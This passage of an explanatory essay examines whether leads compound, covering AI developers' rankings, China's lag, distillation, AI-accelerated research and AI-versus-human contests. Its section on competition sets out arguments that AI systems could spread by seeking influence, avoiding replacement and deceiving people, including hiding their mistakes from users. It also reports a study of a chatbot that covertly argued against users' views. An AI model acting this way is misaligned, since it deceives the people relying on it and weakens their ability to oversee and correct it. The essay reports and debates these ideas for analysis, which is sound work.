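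This part of the argument works only if growth has already become extremely fast. At today's growth rates, an economy that lost two-thirds of its output would take decades to recover, and few governments would survive the attempt. The calculation also assumes that the leader would not lose a larger share of its output than other countries, which is doubtful if those countries could keep trading among themselves.

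### Can followers copy fast enough?

Davidson finds diffusion a harder objection to answer, because advanced AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. An American company might earn a great deal by selling AI services to a German manufacturer, which would then make new kinds of robots in Germany. Each generation of robots would build the next one there, and local engineers could take them apart. Competing American companies would all want such customers, so only the government could stop the sales, and doing so would greatly reduce American income.

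Davidson therefore adds two more conditions to his requirement of more than half of world output. The country or bloc must be willing to sacrifice short-term output and organised well enough to block diffusion. He thinks a bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries might meet these conditions by extending existing controls on chips. He thinks a small group that had seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and economy might also meet them.

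Kokotajlo replied that even a small country might outgrow the world without this effort, if its lead were long enough and others did not attack or blockade it. People steal secrets and take products apart at a human pace, so if AI made the leader's progress a hundred times as fast, a product might be obsolete before foreign engineers understood it. Secrets would also be easier to keep, because AI systems would replace the employees who now know them and might leak them.

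Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, and that copying a product should speed up at least as much as inventing it, since the copier starts with clues. He also suspected that companies reveal more by selling products and publishing than spies steal. Kokotajlo agreed that technology would still spread quickly if followers had equally good AI, but he expected a follower six months behind to have much weaker AI when it mattered.

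In the formula for a gap that levels off, the final lead depends on how much AI speeds up the follower's copying relative to the leader's advantage. If φ is again 0.1 and λ is −0.2, the leader ends up 1.65 times ahead. If AI makes both the advantage and the copying ten times as fast, φ becomes 1, λ becomes −2, and the leader still ends up 1.65 times ahead. If only the advantage speeds up and copying stays at a human pace, the log gap rises towards 5, which would put the leader about 13 times ahead after three years and about 150 times ahead eventually. If the advantage becomes ten times as fast and copying five times as fast, the lead levels off at 2.7 to one. Slow copying can therefore produce near-dominance even when λ is negative and AI progress does not reinforce a lead by itself.

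The follower's access to good AI may depend on the leader's decisions. Parker Whitfill imagines that OpenAI uses each of its models to train the next, up to GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop the earlier models. OpenAI might forbid this, but Whitfill doubts it could enforce the ban legally or technically. It could instead keep GPT-8 for its own researchers, but it would then lose the revenue from customers.

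## How long leads between AI developers have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for about a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, no model since has led for even a third as long. OpenAI's o1 came closest, leading for a little over three months.

First place began to change often after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes since then, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. In some of these changes, a company replaced its own model, as when OpenAI's o1 followed its o1-mini. On Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's scores, the record has passed from one developer to another 12 times.

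The table lists some of the leaders and draws partly on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index in June 2026 to give more weight to tasks in which a model works as an agent, so earlier and later scores are not comparable.

| Date | Leading public model | Developer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Epoch |
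| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | Epoch |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Epoch |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Epoch |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | Epoch |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Artificial Analysis |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Artificial Analysis |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Epoch |
| 23 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis |
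| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Artificial Analysis |
| 17 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis |

Only selected users could try Gemini 4 Carbon when it took first place. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was still ahead on 3 December on a related index used by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

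The margins are usually small. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that GPT-5.2 led with 50 points to its rivals' 49 and 48. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 led Epoch's index by 161 points to 160. After reasoning models appeared, Epoch AI found, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, so a one-point lead equals less than four weeks of progress. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of each other on Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. A 25-point lead there means that people prefer the leader's answer about 54% of the time, the same share of points that Roger Federer won.

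### Release dates and hidden models

First place can change every seven weeks even when a developer's underlying advantage lasts longer. Suppose four equally good companies each release a model every 28 weeks, evenly spaced, and each model is better than all the earlier ones. First place then changes every seven weeks, although no company gains or loses ground. Even a company that was always two months ahead could lose first place repeatedly, because a rival's newest model might be better than a model it had released five months earlier.

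Public rankings also leave out models that developers haven't released. If two laboratories are equally advanced but one tests its models for a month before release and the other for four months, the more cautious laboratory looks three months behind. Unreleased models matter more to whether a lead compounds, because developers can use them in research before anyone else has access.

Sutton had more than 20 years of data on 45 Japanese industries, enough to compare their record with what chance alone would produce. A dozen changes of leader among a few AI companies are too few for a similar test. But being first in the public rankings has not so far been enough to stay first, since rivals have overtaken every leader before the current one.

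### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. Raschka measured the lag of these models by finding the first day on which a public closed-weight model had matched each one's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

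The lag depends on when someone measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175. These four show no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which the gap widens with each new kind of model and then closes.

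Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity, where Epoch put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

A lag of a few months means a larger capability gap when the leaders are improving faster. The table shows how many points on Epoch's index separate leader and follower at different rates of progress.

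| Yearly rise in the best score | Gap with a four-month lag | Gap with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points (roughly the pace before April 2024) | 2.3 points | 4.1 points |
| 14 points | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 28 points | 9.3 points | 16.3 points |

The gap may already have widened in this way. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were behind by an average of four months and 8 points in the first five months of 2026. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag would equal fewer than 5 points.

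Followers can trail by fewer months without catching up in ability if the best models are improving faster. The middle of AISI's range for the lag fell from about eight months to five and a half. If the best models' progress in cybersecurity became 45% faster over the same period, the gap in ability stayed the same.

All these figures measure the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which can be much longer if the follower relies on copying. In Gan's example, such a follower is six months behind but would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

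A steady lag is therefore weak evidence against dominance. In Davidson's formula, the follower never falls more than three years behind, yet it ends up with less than 1% of output.

### The United States and China

According to Epoch AI, every model that set a record on its index from 2023 onwards came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

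By some measures, the American lead over China has recently been smaller. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A model can match the leaders in general and still be behind in cybersecurity, so this doesn't show that Amodei was wrong. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became available in October, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and that the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53.

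The difference in computing power is much larger. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

A rough calculation shows how far Chinese developers offset their lower spending on computing power. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* finds that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that spends a tenth as much is 20 months behind in spending. If its models are only seven months behind, it performs as if it spent a little under half as much. Greater efficiency, including copying, must then account for the difference, a factor of four or five. Some Chinese companies have more computing power than MiniMax and Zhipu, so the true factor may be smaller.

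Epoch thinks the overall gap in computing power has probably not changed much, which would help explain the steady lag. It expects the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while China faces export controls and makes fewer advanced chips. But Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad or smuggle chips, and China may eventually catch up in chipmaking.

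### How followers catch up

Leaders can use published methods as well as followers can, so copying narrows the gap only if followers gain more from it than leaders do. If a new technique makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power can still do only a tenth as much training.

Some copying is quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. But even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. Epoch also observes that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need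 to do if they could just copy the results.

Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge both to and from the leading developers. The leaders can pay more, and Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Epoch considers distillation the most promising method for followers. The follower asks a rival's stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Training on about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, can transfer DeepSeek-R1's abilities to another model. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude.

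Smaller distilled models retain less of the original model's ability. On a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation makes training several times more efficient, which narrows a tenfold gap in computing power without closing it.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, or training on Claude's outputs. But Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that distillation contributed at most a small part of the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. On that view, Moonshot succeeded mainly by improving its own data, algorithms and training tasks, with far fewer resources than its American rivals. If so, a leader that kept its best models private would slow such a company only slightly.

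### Faster research at Anthropic

Leaders may pull ahead by using their own models in research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to measure this effect. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and AI use.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

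| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

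*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. People can still produce large jumps. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (Forecasting AI Futures) analyses one such jump, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic credited to human research done without significant help from AI.

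Outsiders cannot check much of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors move faster, so the redactions are an attempt to limit diffusion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could miss the acceleration and see a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

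Doubling the pace of AI progress probably requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from both better software and more computing power for training. If software used to provide between half and two-thirds of progress, it must now advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their labour, the labour must speed up by the square of the increase in software progress. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times after allowing for some uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because easy discoveries run out faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve times.

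By the same reasoning, there is a limit to how quickly better AI assistants can widen a lead. Suppose AI makes one laboratory's researchers ten times as fast and its rival's five times as fast, and software used to provide half of all progress. The first laboratory then progresses at about 2.1 times the old pace and its rival at 1.6 times. If they start level, the rival is only a little under three months behind after a year, even though its researchers work half as fast. The lead would grow faster if it also widened the first laboratory's advantage in AI assistants.

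METR studied only Anthropic, so it could not establish whether the company is accelerating more than OpenAI or Google. Both rivals' models were close behind Anthropic's in the November rankings, which suggests any difference in pace has not yet produced a large public lead. But most changes in first place since 2023 happened before AI sped up research this much, so they are weak evidence about how long future leads will last.

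### Does first place bring more money?

Revenue pays for computing power, which helps build better models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

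Anthropic grew this quickly even though it lost first place on Epoch's index in 2024 and did not regain it until June 2026. Its customers may have cared more about particular jobs, such as programming, than about overall rank. OpenAI held first place for much of that time and grew more slowly, although it was a larger company. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly.

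Small differences in general ability don't predict revenue growth well, but a gap in growth rates could quickly produce dominance if it lasted. If two companies started with equal revenue, and one grew tenfold a year while the other grew 3.5-fold, the faster one would have 99% of their combined revenue after about four and a half years. By then its revenue would be more than 25,000 times what it started with, which is impossible for a company that already earns tens of billions of dollars. Growth has to slow before that point, and the outcome depends on which company slows more.

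Cheaper models limit how much of the market a leader can take. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Developers may coexist because they serve different customers.

A developer must also greatly outspend its rival to gain a long lead in ability. If spending on computing power grows fourfold a year and everything else is equal, a seven-month lead requires about 2.2 times the rival's spending, a 14-month lead five times, and a two-year lead 16 times.

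### When a leader chooses to wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

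The effect may be this small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The training run can then use whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime, so the model may arrive later but be better. Other developers can also keep to their own schedules.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If a new model would have made that research 10% faster, the wait delays it by a little more than a day.

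The six-week delay could matter more for Anthropic's rank, because the median model has stayed in first place for only slightly longer than that. A rival could take the lead before Anthropic's next model is ready. The leader Gan describes could slow down safely because its follower mostly copied, but OpenAI and Google do a lot of their own research.

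## Contests between AI systems and people

Rival developers can stay close for years because each learns from the other. But people improve far more slowly than AI systems do, so once a system matches them, its edge may be small only briefly before it grows. The speed of that growth may then matter more than whether a small edge compounds over repeated contests.

### Chess

Chess has the longest record of contests between AI systems and people. On its Elo rating scale, a lead of 7 points corresponds to a 51% score, 70 points to 60%, and 400 points to about 91%. The table shows the rating leads that correspond to the results of six well-known matches.

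| Date | Program and opponent | Program's score | Implied rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Deep Blue v Garry Kasparov | 2 out of 6 | −120 |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue v Garry Kasparov | 3.5 out of 6 | 60 |
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz v Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 8 | 0 |
| Early 2003 | Deep Junior v Garry Kasparov | 3 out of 6 | 0 |
| June 2005 | Hydra v Michael Adams | 5.5 out of 6 | 420 |
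| Late 2006 | Deep Fritz v Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 6 | 120 |

Six games are too few to measure a rating, and the chess programs ran on very different hardware. Even so, programs went from roughly level with the best players to clearly better in about four years. The best programs now have ratings above 3,600 on enthusiast-run lists, while the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The comparison is rough because the two scales come from separate groups of players. Still, with a rating gap of 750, the best human would be expected to score just over 1% of the available game points.

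In chess, a small edge takes hundreds of games to outweigh luck. Leading players and programs met for only six or eight games every year or two, so the programs' edge became large before it could show in the results. IBM retired Deep Blue after its victory, and later programs improved through faster chips, better search methods and, from 2017, neural networks that learned by playing against themselves, not because earlier programs had won.

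For a time, a person and a program together were better than either alone. In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov with both allowed to consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, probably because the computers caught the kind of tactical mistakes that had given Kasparov his advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later wrote that the mixed teams in that event outplayed even the strongest programs. The mixed teams' advantage lasted perhaps a decade. As programs gained several hundred more rating points, a person who overruled one was increasingly likely to be wrong.

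Professional chess players still exist because tournament organisers ban computer help and spectators still want to watch people play. Human players kept a source of income for which they don't compete with programs, much as the bacteria coexisted by using different resources.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is now where chess was around 2002. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. For each question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it. The bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of that ratio. If the bots gave the outcome 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score about −15.

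The same ratio determines how wealth shifts between traders in Blume and Easley's betting market. The scores in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, can therefore be used to estimate roughly how long the professionals would have needed to win nearly all the bots' money if both sides had started with the same amount.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Questions until professionals hold 99% of the money |
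|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 41 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 52 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 26 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 23 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | about 370 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about 1,800 |

The teams share about 100 questions each season, and in mid-2025 the professionals' edge was large enough to produce dominance within a quarter of a season. A year later they would have needed about 18 seasons, or six years, and only if the bots stopped improving. The summer result was a statistical tie. By the usual standard, the teams would have to answer nearly 600 times as many questions before a lead of 0.26 points could be distinguished from luck.

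Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters, because a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a separate test, which compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, cautions that open tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so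 he has no obvious reason to play down the AI systems' results.

De Neufville also notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. He estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Some of the people in these contests may therefore resemble the mixed chess teams of 2005, and their scores may overstate what people can do alone.

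AI and people may not be tied on every kind of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well AI can judge what would happen if a particular party won, which is closer to what a government or company needs to know.

### Poker and trading

In poker, the edge also passed quickly from people to programs. In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost about $9 a hand to four professionals over 80,000 hands. In January 2017 its successor, Libratus, won about $15 a hand against another four over 120,000 hands. Although poker has an explicit bankroll, the players' chips returned to $20,000 at the start of every hand, so nobody could go broke and earlier winnings could not pay for larger bets. Libratus did benefit from repetition,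 because each night it worked out better replies to the bets its opponents had used to probe for weaknesses. This helped it whether it had won or lost that day.

Trading contests let gains and losses accumulate, but the evidence from them is thin. In December 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Aster gave 70 people and 30 AI agents $10,000 each. ForkLog's *Human Team Defeated by AI in Aster Trading Tournament* reports that the people lost 32% of their money and the agents lost 4.5%. If two groups started with equal amounts and repeated those results for 14 rounds, the agents would hold 99% of the remaining money, though they would have lost nearly half of what they started with.

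The agents did better mainly by avoiding ruin. According to the organiser's account, published by The Daily Hodl (2026), 43% of the people lost so much that the exchange closed their positions, while none of the agents did. But a human trader made the largest profit, $13,650. People who compete for first place with someone else's money have a reason to gamble, so the contest may be weak evidence of how they would handle their own savings.

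AI agents do not reliably make money either. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* describes a contest in autumn 2025 in which six models also started with $10,000 each. After 16 days they had lost about 30% of their combined money. DeepSeek's model finished second. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes six weeks of currency trading in which a DeepSeek model came last with a 15% loss. Alibaba's Qwen came first in both contests. Because there were only two contests, both short and with different versions of the models, the results cannot separate skill from luck.

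There is one report of very fast compounding. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on events. That would mean the money doubled about every two weeks. Another seven months at the same rate would bring the total to more than $110 billion, but long before then the AI's own bets would move prices against it and it would run out of people to bet with.

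A forecaster can also beat most people without beating the market. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they had seen, and none demonstrably did better. The professional traders interviewed in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships.

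### Persuasion

AI systems now have a clear edge in persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose the issues, researched them in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. They seem to have this edge mainly because they can supply more information in the same time. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to reply at human speed and length.

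Repeating a contest does not necessarily enlarge a small capability edge. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single conversation moved it by 21.

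On the experiment's more precise scale, one conversation had about 11 times the effect of eight weeks of covert influence. The covert effect would take about 85 weeks to match one conversation if it kept adding up and none of it faded, but it probably would fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. If a monthly conversation moved someone's opinion by 10 points and 40% of the accumulated change survived each month, the total would level off just below 17 points.

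The experiment did not test repeated open persuasion, which might achieve more. But people can decline such conversations and most have no reason to seek them out, so even a campaign with the most persuasive AI would have to get voters to talk to it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over to real politics.

### Whether competition will push people out

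Some writers expect people to lose ground because the institutions that use AI compete with each other, even if no AI system defeats people directly. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, makes an evolutionary version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inherited traits, and differences in how well variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers build many different systems and base new ones on old ones, and users adopt some more widely than others. He expects companies and armies that wait for human approval to lose to those that let AI act, which will lead people to hand over more and more decisions. The systems that spread furthest may then be those best at gaining influence and avoiding replacement, even by deceiving people.

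Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that the process looks more like domestication. Wild wolves had to look after themselves, but people bred dogs to be docile. Developers and customers can likewise choose obedient AI systems, and it is unclear whether even fierce competition would favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

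Their reply depends on buyers being able to recognise obedience. Dog breeders did not have to worry that a dog was only pretending to be tame. A company can easily see which AI system earns it more money, but it may not notice that the same system hides its mistakes.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a different argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025, which applies even if no AI system seeks power. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these systems need human participation. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can neglect people with less harm to themselves, and those that spend less on people may outcompete the rest. Each loss of human influence makes others more likely. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence the government,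 which then has less reason to protect workers. People may also find it harder to organise resistance once strikes are less effective.

If selection worked only by driving firms out of business, AI could displace people very slowly. A firm that relied on AI and grew three percentage points a year faster than one that relied on people would need about 150 years to grow from equal size to 99 times its rival's size, and American factories survive with half the productivity of their better rivals. But a firm can also copy its competitor and replace its own staff within a few years. Diffusion protects the side that is behind in contests between developers, but it hurts people here because the practice that spreads is doing without them.

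The weakest step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument may be the assumption that people would not stop the process in time. Voters would still outnumber the owners of AI companies and could use AI advisers to understand what was happening. Governments have restricted profitable practices before, such as child labour. But a country that restricted AI might fall behind others, so the assumption is more plausible where countries compete as fiercely as firms do.

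### Who keeps the winnings

An AI system that wins usually does not keep the prize. The makers of the Metaculus bots competed for $50,000 in the spring of 2026, and Aster's trading agents did not own the profits they made. If Anna has an AI system play cards for her, she keeps the coins. Her fortune may compound, but she is then competing with Ben, who can rent an AI system too. If both use similar machines, the gap between them may narrow, as it did in Kasparov's second match with Topalov, while the company that supplies the machines collects a fee from both.

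This weakens the claim that AI systems will accumulate everything, but it doesn't mean that most people will be better off. If AI did all the work, income would go to whoever owned the AI systems, the data centres and the land. A worker with no savings would lose their wage and receive none of the profits. Ownership could therefore become concentrated among a few people even if AI systems owned nothing.

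Legal ownership also does not guarantee control. A shareholder who cannot follow an AI manager's decisions may own a company without being able to direct it. Competition could make this worse by favoring funds that pay their owners less. Suppose two funds of equal size both earn 8% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays out 3% of the value it had at the start of each year. After about 160 years, the fund that reinvests everything has 99% of their combined wealth. An AI system managing that fund could control most of the wealth without owning it. The owners could still end the arrangement at any time before then if they noticed and the law supported them.

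### Working for less than it costs to live

Economists often argue that people will still have work even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system on one server can write 20 reports or answer 40 phone calls in an hour, while a person can write one report or answer 10 calls. The system gives up two calls for each report it writes and the person gives up 10, so both can gain if the person answers calls and the system writes reports. In an hour, the person's 10 calls save the system 15 minutes, in which it can write five reports. If the person receives two of those in return, they have twice as many as they could have written alone.

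But no employer would pay the person more than the cost of those 15 minutes of server time. If the server costs $200 an hour, the wage could be as high as $50, but if it costs $2 an hour, the limit is 50 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees that a mutually beneficial trade exists, but the wage may be too low to live on.

The dispute therefore depends on how scarce computing power will be. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith argued that computing power will always have more valuable uses than some of the tasks people can do, so people could keep those jobs at good wages. Matthew Barnett was more pessimistic in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), arguing that if companies can keep adding AI workers faster than they can expand land, energy and other resources, the value of an extra worker, human or AI, will fall.

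Horses are an uncomfortable precedent for workers competing with AI. Britain had more than three million horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that there was always some wage at which horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Unlike horses, people can own shares, vote and receive public support, so a fall in wages need not leave them poor. Whether it did would depend on how widely people shared the income from AI, and on whether those who no longer worked could still defend their claim to it.

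## Resets, coalitions and rules that interrupt compounding

A lead that compounds can stay small if something keeps interrupting it. A new technology may make the leader's skills worthless, a court may break up a dominant company, or weaker states may unite against a stronger one. The effect depends on how often these interruptions happen and how far each one sets the leader back.

Suppose the log gap between a leader and its rival grows by g a year and returns to zero at random moments, r times a year on average. The leader needs (ln x)/g years without a reset to get x times ahead. At any given moment, the chance that the last reset was more than t years ago is e^(−rt), so the chance of finding the leader more than x times ahead is

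x^(−r/g).

Zanette and Manrubia (2021), in *Fat Tails and Black Swans*, derive the distribution behind this formula, mainly with financial gains and crashes in mind. The table applies the formula to a log gap that grows by 0.1 a year.

| Average time between resets | Chance of a lead above 2 times | Above 10 times | Above 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 years | 50% | 10% | 1% |
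| 20 years | 71% | 32% | 10% |
| 30 years | 79% | 46% | 22% |
| 100 years | 93% | 79% | 63% |

The chance of a lead of a given size depends only on the ratio of the reset rate, r, to the rate at which leads grow, g. If AI made leads grow ten times as fast and resets still came every 10 years, the chance of a hundredfold lead would rise from 1% to 63%. Resets would have to come every year to bring it back to 1%.

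Resets also make it take longer for the leader to first get 100 times ahead. This takes 46 years without resets, about 110 years on average with resets every 30 years, and about 990 years with resets every 10 years.

A short record can hide how large an advantage can grow between resets. At each step in one of Zanette and Manrubia's simulations, a quantity has a 10% chance of returning to its starting value and otherwise grows by 10%. Its long-run average is 10 times the starting value, but the running average was still far from that after 10,000 steps, because so much of the long-run average comes from rare, very long stretches without a reset. A few decades without an overwhelming leader are therefore weak evidence that resets come often enough to prevent one.

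Many resets remove only part of a lead. If g is 0.1 and resets come every 10 years, the log gap averages 1 (a 2.7-fold lead) when each reset removes all of it and 2 (a 7.4-fold lead) when each removes half. Breaking a company into two equal parts is a weaker measure, because it reduces the log gap by 0.69 however large the lead is. Break-ups would have to come more than once every seven years to stop this lead from growing. The shared wealth tax in the yard-sale model is more like a small, continuous reset.

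Some leaders might escape resets altogether. Zanette and Manrubia show that the distribution settles down only if resets do not become too rare, or growth too fast, as the lead increases. Suppose a leader can use its size to fend off resets, so that a leader ten times ahead faces a tenth of the usual risk. If g and r both start at 0.1, each new leader has a 37% chance of never facing another reset. Growth that speeds up with size can have the same effect. If the lead grows by 10% a year at first and its growth rate rises in proportion to the lead, it becomes infinite in the formula after 10 years, and the leader again has a 37% chance of reaching that point before a reset.

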